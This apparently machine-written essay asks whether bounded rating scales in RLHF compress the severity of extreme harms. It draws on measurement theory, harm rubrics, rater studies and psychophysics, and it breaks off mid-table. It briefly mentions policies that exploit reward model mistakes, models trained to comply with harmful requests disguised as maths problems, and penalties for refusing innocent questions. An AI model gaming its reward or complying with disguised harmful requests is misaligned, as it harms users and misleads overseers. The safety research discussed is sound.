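# Whether bounded rating scales in human feedback hide the severity of extreme harms

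## How judgments of harm become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers apply it mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say whether they like one, and RLHF turns those judgments into a number that a learning algorithm can raise. People usually give their judgments either as a rating on a short scale, such as 1 to 5, or as a choice between two answers.

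Neither a rating scale nor a choice between two answers gives a rater much room to express the severity of a harm. Severity here means how bad a harm is, including how many times worse it is than another, and not only its rank. A bounded scale has a fixed highest value, so an answer that wastes someone's time may sit only a few points from one that helps to kill thousands of people. A choice between two answers doesn't record how much worse one is than the other. Whether this matters for the finished model depends on how the training works.

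### The training pipeline

RLHF starts with a language model that can already answer questions in a basic way. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the rest into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the policy (the model being trained).

To collect feedback, developers sample answers from the model and show them to raters. Casper and colleagues write the result as y = f(H, x, ε), where x is the answer or pair of answers, H is the person judging, ε is random noise and y is the recorded judgment. The function f covers everything between reading the answer and recording a judgment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a scale from 5, "excellent", down to 1, "very poor: incorrect or unhelpful". Ratings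 like these, on a few ordered categories that usually have verbal labels, are called Likert-style ratings. More commonly, raters see two answers and mark the one they prefer, sometimes on a five-point or eight-point scale that also shows how strongly they prefer it, though most developers keep only the direction of the preference.

Developers next use these judgments to train a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. The reward model is normally a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and an answer together. When the judgments are comparisons, developers fit it using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. Once fitted, the reward model can score any answer, including the great majority that no person will read.

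In the last step the policy writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is now the prompt and y the policy's answer. The first term is the expected reward, meaning the average score over the prompts and the answers the policy gives. In the second, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting point π₀, and β sets the price of moving. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases its scores too hard ends up exploiting its mistakes. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made the recipe standard, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step, by Lambert's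 account. Current pipelines run many more rounds and mix in other kinds of training.

### Four answers of very different severity

Suppose a model gives four answers to four different users, with these severities:

- **A**, a curt answer: 1
- **B**, wrong tax advice that costs the user some money: 10
- **C**, dosage advice that could kill one person: 10,000
- **D**, an answer that contributes to mass deaths: 10,000,000

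The numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration, and someone who thought C was a million times worse than B, rather than a thousand, would not be making an arithmetical error. People dispute whether severity can be quantified this way at all. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) list the idea that all preferences can be quantified and measured as one of the method's inherited assumptions, and note that a minority of economists reject it. The example requires only that the gap between C and D be in some sense vastly larger than the gap between A and B, which most people would accept.

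### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The figures on a rating form look like ordinary numbers, but they do not all support ordinary arithmetic. The usual account of why comes from a Harvard psychologist, Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, who took measurement to be any assignment of numerals to things according to a rule, and then classified scales by how far one may alter the numerals without spoiling them. Apart from nominal scales, on which numbers are mere labels like those on football shirts, he distinguished these:

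| Scale | Permitted change to the numbers | Example | What the numbers support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Ranking, medians |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Also comparing differences, averaging |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length | Also forming ratios |

The last column follows from the principle that a conclusion should not depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) argues that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a sound conclusion about lengths must hold in both. An ordinal scale can be renumbered much more freely, so fewer conclusions hold under every renumbering. Ordinal information therefore gives only the order of cases, while cardinal information also gives the distances between them. An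 interval scale is enough to conclude that the step from C to D is larger than the step from A to B, but concluding that D is a thousand times worse than C requires a ratio scale, with a true zero at "no harm".

Averaging ratings can make the more harmful model look safer, even when the ratings put every answer in the right order. Suppose one model always gives answers like B, while another gives an answer like A 99 times in 100 and an answer like C once. On the stipulated severities, the first model averages 10 and the second about 101, roughly ten times worse. If we replace the severities with ranks, from 1 for A to 4 for D, the averages become 2 and 1.02, and the second model looks safer despite its occasional lethal answer.

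The expected reward in RLHF is an average of this sort. If the scores behind it carry only ordinal information, averaging them is not strictly justified. Stevens tolerated this in practice. He wrote that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal ratings, often with fruitful results, and that the averages go wrong to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal in size. That tolerance is reasonable for a questionnaire on job satisfaction but harder to extend to harm, where, in the figures above, the step from A to B is worth 9 and the step from C to D is worth 9,990,000.

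Statisticians have objected to Stevens's scheme since it was introduced. Velleman and Wilkinson argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who use it to decide which analyses are allowed ignore the early criticisms and decades of later work on data analysis. The scheme is still useful for the more modest purpose of asking what information a score contains before anyone calculates with it.

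### AI judges on scales written for people

The rater is now often another AI model. Lail and Markham (2026) write in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* that scoring by language models has become a scalable alternative to human evaluation in RLHF. The main reason is price. Lambert puts one human preference judgment at a dollar or more and an AI judgment at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI data are biased but not very noisy. Collecting more judgments averages out noise but does not reduce bias, so a judge model that consistently gave similar scores to harms of very different severity would still do so no matter how many answers it graded.

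AI judges mostly use the old rating forms. A typical prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks the judge for a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had twelve graduate students and several models score the same items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and found that people and models agreed best on 0–5. But a scale can produce high agreement without separating severities, since a person and a model that both give C and D the worst possible score agree perfectly. Harm also seems harder to rate than some other qualities. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), prompt wording made almost no difference when AI judges rated the sentiment of sentences, but it did when they rated toxicity. Human annotators also agreed less with each other about toxicity.

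In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model to stop assisting with harmful requests, using rewards calculated from an AI judge's grades. The judge graded each response from 1, a refusal or no real assistance, to 5, complete fulfilment. For a response without visible reasoning, the reward was (5 − g)/4, where g is the grade, so a grade of 1 earned a reward of 1, a 3 earned 0.5 and a 5 earned 0. (If the response included visible reasoning, the judge graded that separately and it counted for a quarter.) The formula assumes that every step on the scale is worth the same, and so treats an ordinal grade as an interval one. As worded, the scale also measures how fully the model complied rather than how much harm would follow, so complete instructions for a petty fraud and complete instructions for a massacre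 both earn a 5.

Responses to harmless requests received scores on the same 0-to-1 scale, with 0 for a refusal or a useless reply. The model therefore lost as much reward for refusing an innocent question as for fully helping with a dangerous one. The training lowered the share of unsafe responses, but Latif and colleagues measured that share by having a judge label each response safe or unsafe, which cannot show whether the remaining failures were mild or grave.

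OpenAI used a related design for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that scores safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 1. The final reward is the product of the two scores. Borderline, low-severity violations get intermediate safety scores, and severe or definitive violations get 0. The reward therefore reflects severity at the mild end, but if C and D both count as severe violations, both get a reward of 0, however helpful they are.

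### From harm to behaviour

Severity has to pass through a chain of conversions before it can affect what a model does:

harm in the world → severity as the rater perceives it → score → fitted reward → behaviour

Some information about severity can be lost before a rater chooses a number. The dosage advice in C may be fluent and confident, and a rater without medical training may think it is a good answer. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. A better scale would not have helped them, because people cannot report the severity of errors they have not noticed.

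The response function is the rule by which a rater turns perceived severity into a score. A rater may see that D is far worse than C but have no way to record the difference on the scale. A ceiling effect occurs when cases of different severity all receive the highest available score for harm. Compression is the broader term for large differences in severity becoming small differences in score, whether or not any case receives the highest score. Lambert's sample scale was written for general quality, not harm, but it shows how easily this happens, because B, C and D could all fit in its lowest category, "incorrect or unhelpful".

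Training the reward model can lose more information about severity. If the model learns only from comparisons, a preference for A over B is recorded the same way as a preference for A over D, however much B and D differ in severity. There is also some evidence that reward models distinguish less finely among bad answers than among good ones. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in the models' vocabularies as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Most replies clustered at low scores, while the few good ones were spread over a higher range. The average score ranged from about −30 in one model to about 17 in another, so a score can be interpreted only relative to others from the same model. Christian and colleagues suggest that the clustering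 may suit the models' purpose, because training pushes the policy toward high scores, where fine distinctions matter. One-word replies to a cheerful question are weak evidence about how reward models score dangerous advice, but the pattern is what we would expect if the models mainly learn to identify the preferred response.

This leaves two separate questions: where along the chain severity is lost, and whether the loss changes what the trained model does. The loss hardly matters if a safe answer to the same prompt scores well above both C and D, because training will then push the policy away from both.

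Losing information about severity can do more damage when the policy must trade one failure against another. An answer like D given once in a million replies adds 10 to the average severity, as much as giving B every time, but on a scale of 1 to 5 it moves the average by at most four millionths of a point. The loss can also matter when every sampled answer to a prompt is bad. Many current algorithms draw a group of answers to one prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves for one such method that a judge who gives the whole group the same score adds nothing to the ranking of the answers. If all the answers to a dangerous request get the worst mark, those marks do not push the policy away from the catastrophic answers toward the merely harmful ones.

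Yuan and colleagues, however, found that a model trained with their bounded reward, which gives intermediate scores to mild violations, failed less severely than one trained simply to comply or refuse. Their method also changed the example answers the model learned from, so the improvement can't be attributed to the graded score alone. Still, the remaining failures became milder even though the reward could not go below zero.

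## What happens at the top of a bounded harm scale

Yuan and colleagues concluded that the remaining failures were milder after a reasoning model graded each unsafe response as Negligible, Low, Moderate or High. A response was graded High if the worst harm it might lead to was high, or if a moderate harm was very likely. High failures fell most visibly on prompts with malicious intent. But High has no upper limit, so the grades would have been the same even if the responses that stayed there had become a hundred times more dangerous.

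### Where current scales put the top category

Other harm scales also end in an open category, though at very different points. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covers models that take images as well as text, has an AI judge rate each answer from −3 to 3. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests what reward models have learned about harm, using labels from 0 to 3. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) and *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) both use AI judges with scales from 1 to 5. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), which is about evaluating safety for real users, uses a scale from 1 to 7. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) grades mistaken medical advice with World Health Organization (WHO) labels, which run from None to Death.

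The table shows where the earlier examples C (dosage advice that could kill one person) and D (an answer that contributes to mass deaths) would probably fall. These placements are inferences from the wording.

| Scale | Worst category | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, −3 to 3 | "extremely harmful", with "clear potential for serious negative consequences" | −2 or −3 | −3 |
| Huo and colleagues, 0 to 3 | "large-scale casualties, economic losses, environmental damage" | 2 | 3 |
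| Khursheed and colleagues, 1 to 5 | "catastrophic" | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| Gaebler and colleagues, 1 to 5 | "fulfills the harmful instruction without meaningful deviation" | Depends on the request | Depends on the request |
| *Safe for Whom?*, 1 to 7 | "Death, permanent disability, complete financial ruin" | 7 | 7 |
| *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, None to Death | Death "caused or brought forward in the short term" | Death | Death |

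A scale that ends at one person's death makes sense for medical advice, since a single patient can hardly suffer anything worse. The same scale would be a poor fit for a general-purpose model with millions of users, some of whom ask about pathogens.

The scale in *Safe RLHF-V* has seven points, but only three describe harm. A bare refusal gets 0, and scores from 1 to 3 are for refusals with increasingly good explanations. An excellent refusal can therefore score three points above a bare one, while an answer that causes "slight negative effects" (−1) scores only two points above one that contributes to mass deaths (−3). Ji and colleagues also graded the images in their dataset as minor, moderate or severe, with separate guidance for each kind of harm. For terrorism, "severe" means an image of violent acts or explicit extremist propaganda, while for deception in personal relationships it includes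 photos of infidelity. Because the labels rate each image relative to its kind of harm, they can't be used to compare severity between kinds.

Of the scales in the table, the one Huo and colleagues used separates C from D most clearly. Its "moderate" label includes the death of individuals, and its "severe" label is for large-scale casualties. Reserving the top of a four-point scale for such extreme harms widens the categories below it, so "moderate" has to cover everything from noticeable damage to a person's death.

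The judge in Gaebler and colleagues grades how far a response advances the user's harmful goal, so its scale measures compliance, like the one Latif and colleagues used. Such a scale tracks severity to some extent among answers to the same request. To get candidate answers at several levels of harm, Gaebler and colleagues had a model soften harmful drafts, for example by replacing a deadly poison with something that would only upset the victim's stomach. The softened answer serves the user's purpose less well, so the judge has good reason to score it below one that names the poison. But when the requests differ, an answer that fully complies with a request for a petty harm gets the same score as one that fully complies with a request for a grave harm.

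### Categories that disappear after rating

Even when raters have separated C from D, researchers often merge the categories before using them. To test whether reward models represent harm internally, Huo and colleagues held each model fixed and trained a small classifier to predict the harm label from the model's internal state. For an easy version of the test, they merged labels 1, 2 and 3 into "harmful" because these "convey similar meanings". For a hard version, they kept label 1 separate and merged 2 and 3, the two labels that distinguish one death from many. Their reasons included keeping the test simple and a shortage of examples in some classes. The highest accuracies were 91% on the easy version and 87% on the hard one, but because both versions merged labels 2 and 3, neither figure measures whether a reward model can distinguish C from D.

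The severity labels come from *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs. The dataset's own training recipe also discards them. It trains a separate model of harmfulness on comparisons between answers and on a mark for each answer, which is +1 if the answer is harmful, whether slightly or catastrophically, and −1 if it is harmless.

Khursheed and colleagues used a cut-off that discards information about severity. They trained a model to answer harmful requests when these were disguised as maths problems, then measured how often it complied. For each request they sampled three answers, had a judge rate each from 1 to 5, and counted the request as harmful if the ratings averaged at least 3. Three answers that each assist a serious non-violent crime meet that threshold, but one catastrophic answer and two refusals average 2.3 and fall below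 it. The cut-off is reasonable for measuring how often a model complies, but it would be a poor way to look for rare catastrophic answers.

### The threshold model

A simple model of the response function makes it easier to see what a bounded scale loses. Suppose a rater perceives an answer's severity as some quantity v and has a scale from 0 to 4. The rater has four thresholds, θ₁ < θ₂ < θ₃ < θ₄, and reports

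score = k when θₖ ≤ v < θₖ₊₁

with 0 for anything below θ₁ and 4 for anything at or above θ₄. Nothing in the model makes the thresholds equally spaced, and different raters can put them in different places. A rater who uses only the ends of the scale has thresholds bunched closely together, while one who gives nearly everything a 2 has θ₂ very low and θ₃ very high. (The set of cases a rater sees also shifts the thresholds.)

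Suppose two raters perceive the severities of A to D exactly as stipulated. The strict rater has thresholds at 3, 30, 300 and 3,000. The sparing rater, who saves the top score for the worst harms, has them at 5, 500, 5,000 and 500,000.

| Answer | Severity | Strict rater | Sparing rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, curt answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, wrong tax advice | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| C, could kill one person | 10,000 | 4 | 3 |
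| D, mass deaths | 10,000,000 | 4 | 4 |

The strict rater's scores show a ceiling effect, because C and D both get the top score although the rater knows D is a thousand times worse. No later calculation on these scores can recover the difference. The sparing rater avoids this tie by setting a higher threshold for the top score, but an answer a thousand times worse than D would still get a 4. Any scale with a highest score will give that score to a range of outcomes.

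The sparing rater's scores put all four answers in the right order, but the small step from A to B and the enormous step from C to D each change the score by one point. Averaging these scores therefore misleads in the same way as averaging ranks. Treating the scale as logarithmic doesn't fix this, because B is ten times worse than A while D is a thousand times worse than C.

Developers lose more information when they pool scores from different people. The strict rater can give a 4 to an answer of severity 3,000, which the sparing rater would score as a 2. If each answer goes to a different rater, the scores can even rank the answers in the wrong order. For example, the strict rater gives a 4 to an answer of severity 5,000, while the sparing rater gives a 3 to C, which is twice as bad.

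### What averaging recovers

If the same people rate every answer, though, differences between raters can help rank the answers. Suppose seven strict raters give both C and D a 4, while three sparing raters give C a 3 and D a 4. D averages 4, and C averages (7 × 4 + 3 × 3)/10 = 3.7. The averages correctly rank D as more harmful, even though the seven strict raters scored the two answers the same.

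In general, the average score of an answer with severity v is

F₁(v) + F₂(v) + F₃(v) + F₄(v)

where Fₖ(v) is the share of raters whose threshold θₖ is at or below v. Near the top everyone's first three thresholds have been passed, so the average is 3 + F₄(v). The gap of 0.3 between C and D is then simply the share of raters whose last threshold lies between them. It would be just as large if D had a severity of 600,000 instead of 10,000,000. It would grow to 0.6 if the group had six sparing members instead of three, with no change in either answer. Averaging recovers order wherever some rater's threshold falls between two cases, but the size of the gap depends on who the raters are. Above the most sparing rater's last threshold, every case averages exactly 4.

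Random variation in one person's judgments has a similar effect. If a rater sometimes gives C a 3 but always gives D a 4, repeated ratings will separate them by an amount that depends on how erratic the rater is.

Many projects don't average their ratings. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* used the more severe label when two raters disagreed about a case. That is a cautious rule for medicine, but it would give C a 4 whenever either rater did, which would tie it with D again. Taking the most common score also produces a tie in the group of ten, because seven of them give C a 4.

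### Measuring whether raters respond to severity

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), from Google, is the most detailed study of how people use safety scales. It starts from a more general version of the threshold model. Each item i has a true severity Vᵢ, which nobody can observe directly. Rater j perceives it as fⱼ(Vᵢ), where fⱼ accounts for the rater's own experience. The probability that the rater gives a score of at least k never falls as perceived severity rises. The sharp thresholds above are the special case in which that probability jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. Mishra and colleagues treat severity as having one dimension but, unlike standard models from educational testing, do not assume that raters share a common scale for it.

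They call a rater responsive to severity if the rater's scores have two properties, ordering and discrimination. Ordering requires that an item with a higher score be at least as likely to exceed any given level of severity as an item with a lower score. Discrimination requires that items above a given level of severity be at least as likely to reach any given score as items below it. A rater can have one property without much of the other. For example, a rater who gives harmless items a 0 and harmful items random scores from 1 to 4 discriminates well but does not order degrees of harm.

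Since true severity cannot be observed, Mishra and colleagues replace it with a binary reference U, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. In one version, trained raters follow written guidelines to mark each item safe or unsafe. In the other, U comes from the crowd's scores, excluding those of the group being evaluated. They split the crowd's 0 to 4 scale at 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn and average the results.

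Monotonic precision area measures ordering. For each score s, let P(s) be the share of items with that score that the reference marks unsafe. These shares should rise with the score. For each s the metric adds up

P(s) − max{P(0), …, P(i)}, for i = 0, 1, …, s − 1

so a score earns credit for exceeding the highest share reached so far, and loses credit if it falls below. The total over all scores is then divided by its largest possible value, which is 6 on a scale from 0 to 4. If the shares were 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, for example, the total would be 4.2 and the metric 0.7.

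Weighted recall area measures discrimination. It is the sum over all scores s of

P(S < s | U = 0) × P(S = s | U = 1)

which works out as the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a strictly higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Ties earn nothing. Mishra and colleagues combine the two areas by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low.

They argue that familiar statistics fail to detect the ordering problem, and support this with a simulation of 30 raters scoring 1,000 items. When the simulated raters gave most items a 0 and scattered higher scores at random over the severe ones, monotonic precision area fell sharply, while rank correlations barely changed. When raters lowered many of their scores, weighted recall area fell and monotonic precision area changed little. The same patterns appeared on longer scales with top scores from 6 to 24.

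### Differences between groups of raters

Mishra and colleagues applied the metrics to two public datasets. The first contains AI-generated images paired with their prompts. Crowd raters scored each pair from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), and five experts marked it safe or unsafe. The crowd raters fall into 30 groups by ethnicity, age and gender, and each group's score for a pair is the one its members gave most often.

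With the experts as the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the others, but they had the lowest monotonic precision area. This means their higher scores were less reliable signs of what the experts considered unsafe. Among East Asian raters overall, the share of unsafe images did not rise consistently as scores went from 1 to 3. With the rest of the crowd as the reference, groups of Black raters came lowest on both metrics. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgment may miss how historically marginalised groups see harm, and that the expert guidelines may cover this better. A low result therefore means disagreement with a particular reference, not necessarily careless rating. The researchers explicitly advise against using the metrics to exclude groups.

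Raters also used the scale differently for different kinds of harm. On sexual images, the monotonic precision area was 0.45 for White raters and 0.34 for Latinx raters. On violent images, it was 0.31 for White raters and 0.25 for East Asian raters. The weighted recall area on violent images was between 0.50 and 0.55 for every ethnic group, which means that an image the experts called unsafe got a higher score than one they called safe only about half the time. Some of the remaining pairs were ties. Crowd raters responded less to bias than to sexual or violent content, and Mishra and colleagues say this is because bias is harder to judge objectively.

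The second dataset has 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The analysis groups raters by combinations of age, sexuality and how important religion is to them, and compares each group with the rest of the crowd. Groups for whom religion was important had lower monotonic precision area, as did LGBTQ+ groups. Raters aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined results. Earlier work on the same data found that religious raters tended to give higher toxicity scores. By the new metric, those higher scores also corresponded less closely to what other people found severe.

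Under the threshold model, this is good evidence that people's thresholds differ systematically between groups. An average score therefore depends partly on which raters were recruited.

### Why a binary reference cannot test distances at the extreme

The metrics of Mishra and colleagues cannot show whether raters convey how much worse a catastrophe is than an ordinary violation. For example, a reference might mark half of a set of images safe and the other half, which range from mildly offensive to atrocious, unsafe. One rater gives every safe image a 0 or a 1 and picks 2, 3 or 4 at random for each unsafe image. Another gives every safe image a 0 and uses 1 to 4 for four increasing degrees of harm. The random rater gets a perfect score of 1 on both metrics. The careful rater also gets 1 for weighted recall area, but only 0.67 for monotonic precision area, because that formula rewards balanced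 use of the scale around the line between safe and unsafe. Neither metric gives the careful rater credit for distinguishing degrees of harm, because the reference marks all the unsafe images the same.

In practice, Mishra and colleagues reduce this problem by using many references. Five experts may have different thresholds for calling an image unsafe, so more of them will tend to call a worse image unsafe. Averaging raters with different thresholds has the same effect and the same limit. On average, 4.09 of the five experts gave the same verdict on an image. Once all five call an image unsafe, no increase in its severity can change the reference. The crowd reference, like the ratings, has a maximum of 4.

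The definition of responsiveness is no stricter. Both properties require only that probabilities do not fall as scores or severity rise, so a rater who gave C a 3 and D a 4 could fully satisfy them. The simulated severities came from a normal distribution, so hardly any item was far more severe than the others. Testing whether ratings capture how much worse one item is than another would require a reference that measures those differences, such as expected deaths or numbers that other people had given without an upper limit.

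### The case for short scales

The most obvious advantage of short scales is speed. Choosing among four described levels should take less thought than coming up with a number, which matters when a dataset has hundreds of thousands of answers.

Agreement is another, as the grading experiment with graduate students suggested. Ji and colleagues introduced minor, moderate and severe labels in *Safe RLHF-V* partly to make labelling more consistent. They also trained two versions of a content filter, one on safe and unsafe labels alone and one on the graded labels. The graded version was right about whether content was harmful 85% of the time, against 78% for the other, and it wrongly flagged 20% of harmless items instead of 47%. So a few coarse severity levels can provide useful information even when the only decision is whether content is harmful.

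A short scale can also be tied to written policy. *PKU-SafeRLHF* defines severity partly by the response a harm would require. Victims recover from minor harm without outside help, moderate harm calls for professionals or the government, and severe harm requires national or international resources. These definitions draw on film and video game ratings, emergency management, and Anthropic's policy for handling increasingly dangerous models. A company can attach a different action to each level, and two raters who disagree can argue about whether a harm would really need an international response. It is harder to see how they would settle whether D deserves a score of 10 million or 50 million.

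A model may not learn severity levels even when they are precisely defined. The filter that Ji and colleagues trained on their labels identified 85% of moderate cases but only 64% of severe ones and 47% of minor ones. Its overall accuracy on severity was 85%, but that figure is a poor guide to its performance on severe cases.

Written definitions also reduce what averaging can recover. If they succeed in making all raters use the same thresholds, no rater's threshold for the top category will fall between two cases in it, and adding more raters will not separate those cases. Training raters to use the same thresholds removes reversals between strict and sparing raters, but it also makes the ties at the ceiling exact.

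## Category ratings and magnitude estimation in psychophysics

Mishra and colleagues had to use a safe-or-unsafe verdict in place of true severity, because nobody can measure how harmful an image is. The problem is easier in psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, because experimenters can measure exactly how much more energy one sound carries than another. Since the 1950s, psychologists have had people judge the same sounds, lights and weights both on short scales and with numbers that have no upper limit. The two kinds of judgment differ systematically, and psychologists have long argued about which, if either, is distorted.

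### Magnitude estimation and the power law

Magnitude estimation has no upper limit on responses. Its main advocate was Stevens, who also sorted scales into ordinal, interval and ratio. *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* (Stevens, 1958) describes the procedure. An experimenter plays a reference tone, called the modulus, and assigns it a number, such as 10. The experimenter then plays other tones in an irregular order, and the listener gives each one a number in proportion to how loud it seems. A tone that seems twice as loud as the modulus gets 20, and one that seems a fifth as loud gets 2. The listener can answer 5,000 if a tone seems loud enough. In another version, the experimenter sets no modulus and listeners choose their own. Stevens advised taking the median of the answers because an occasional listener may stray from the rest by any amount.

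Results from many senses fit one formula, which psychologists now call Stevens's power law:

sensation = k × intensityᵃ

The constant k depends on the choice of units, while the exponent a differs from one sense to another. Multiplying the intensity by a given factor multiplies the sensation by the same factor at any starting intensity, and a determines how large that second factor is. For loudness, a is about 0.3 when intensity means sound energy. Since 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2, a sound must carry ten times the energy to seem twice as loud. For electric current through the fingers, a is about 3.5, so doubling the current makes the shock feel about eleven times as strong.

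Gustav Fechner had proposed a different law in the nineteenth century, and he built it from just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes people can detect. These are roughly a fixed percentage of the starting intensity. If the percentage is 10, people can just tell 110 from 100, and 1,100 from 1,000. Fechner assumed that every just-noticeable difference adds the same amount of sensation. A tenfold rise in intensity contains about 24 such steps whether it starts from 100 or from 1,000, so it always adds the same amount, which makes sensation logarithmic:

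sensation = c × log(intensity / threshold)

The table shows loudness under both laws. In the power law column, a 40-decibel sound has a loudness of 1. In the Fechner column, the same sound has a loudness of s, and each tenfold rise in energy adds 1.

| Sound level (decibels) | Energy | Power law | Fechner's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 | s |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | s + 1 |
| 60 | 100 | 4 | s + 2 |
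| 70 | 1,000 | 8 | s + 3 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 16 | s + 4 |

Under the power law, going from 70 to 80 decibels adds eight times as much loudness as going from 40 to 50, while under Fechner's law both steps add the same loudness.

Stevens thought Fechner's assumption was false. He measured loudness in sones, a unit derived from people's judgments of how many times louder one sound is than another. He wrote that listeners would confuse tones of 100 and 101 sones more often than tones of 1 and 1.5 sones, although the first pair is twice as far apart. If so, how easily people can tell two things apart is a poor guide to the distance between them. The same problem arises for anyone who infers differences in severity from how often raters prefer one answer to another. But Stevens's argument relies on the sone scale, so it assumes that people's judgments of ratios are sound.

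### The bend in category ratings

Stevens and Eugene Galanter compared the two kinds of judgment in *Ratio Scales and Category Scales for a Dozen Perceptual Continua* (1957). A continuum is any dimension along which stimuli vary, such as loudness. On a category scale, which is like a Likert-style scale, people try to space the categories evenly. *On the psychophysical law* (Stevens, 1957) lists eight continua on which category ratings, plotted against magnitude, rose steeply at first and flattened toward the top: length, area, number, duration, heaviness, lightness, brightness and loudness. On four others, visual position, inclination, proportion and pitch, the plot was roughly straight.

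Stevens called the first group prothetic, meaning that they concern how much of something there is, and the second metathetic, meaning that they concern what kind it is or where it is. Severity is a matter of how much, so by analogy we might expect ratings of harm to bend as well, though none of the twelve continua involved harm.

He attributed this to changes in people's sensitivity along the scale. He reasoned that people make the categories narrow near the bottom, where they notice small differences, and wide near the top, where the same difference is harder to detect.

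For loudness, category ratings grow roughly as the square root of judged magnitude. Marks (1974), in *On scales of sensation*, collected exponents from several dozen sets of judgments. The median was 0.54 when people judged magnitudes or ratios, and half that, 0.27, when they rated sounds in categories or judged the intervals between them. (These exponents are for sound pressure and would be half as large for sound energy.) The relation can curve more sharply than a square root. According to Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978), in *Nonmetric tests of ratio vs. subtractive theories of stimulus comparison*, the psychologist Warren Torgerson observed that it is often close to logarithmic.

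Suppose stimuli range in magnitude from 1 to 100, and people rate each one from 1 to 7. The table shows the magnitude that corresponds to each rating on each of the two curves.

| Rating | Square-root curve | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 49 | 22 |
| 6 | 72 | 46 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 |

The step from 6 to 7 covers about five times as much magnitude as the step from 1 to 2 on the square-root curve, and about 46 times as much on the logarithmic curve. If the magnitudes are right, treating the steps as equal undervalues differences at the top by those factors relative to differences at the bottom. Rounding to whole numbers makes this worse, because on the logarithmic curve everything from 68 to 100 gets a 7, while only stimuli below about 1.5 get a 1.

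A scale with more points wouldn't straighten the curve. In one procedure Stevens describes, people positioned markers along a steel bar instead of choosing categories. They spaced the markers to match the apparent gaps between the stimuli, and the results showed the same bias.

Eisler and Montgomery (1974), in *On theoretical and realizable ideal conditions in psychophysics*, found the downward bend in every group average, with both 7-point and 15-point scales. They played ten levels of noise between 40 and 110 decibels. For magnitude estimation, they assigned the number 10 to a noise of medium intensity. For category rating, they told listeners that the weakest noise was a 1 and the strongest a 7, or a 15 on the longer scale. Individual listeners, who judged every noise 50 times, varied a great deal. The relation was nearly straight for some, S-shaped for others and clearly bent for others,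 so an average curve can describe a particular rater poorly.

Eisler and Montgomery were also testing a more exact version of Stevens's explanation. Let x be the magnitude estimate of a stimulus and y its category rating, and let σₓ and σᵧ be how much one person's answers vary when the same stimulus comes up again. They proposed that

dy/dx = σᵧ / σₓ

Category ratings rise slowly where magnitude estimates vary widely. If σₓ grows in proportion to x while σᵧ stays the same, the right-hand side of the equation becomes a constant divided by x, so y is the logarithm of x. The equation predicted the category scales well from the magnitude scales and the variability of both. On this account, category ratings mostly measure how well people can tell stimuli apart, so they resemble Fechner's scale more than Stevens's.

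Even so, the bend alone would not make a catastrophe look like an ordinary bad answer. We can apply the two curves to the assumed severities of answers A to D, on a scale where A is rated 1 and D is rated 7.

| Answer | Severity | Square-root curve | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, curt answer | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B, wrong tax advice | 10 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
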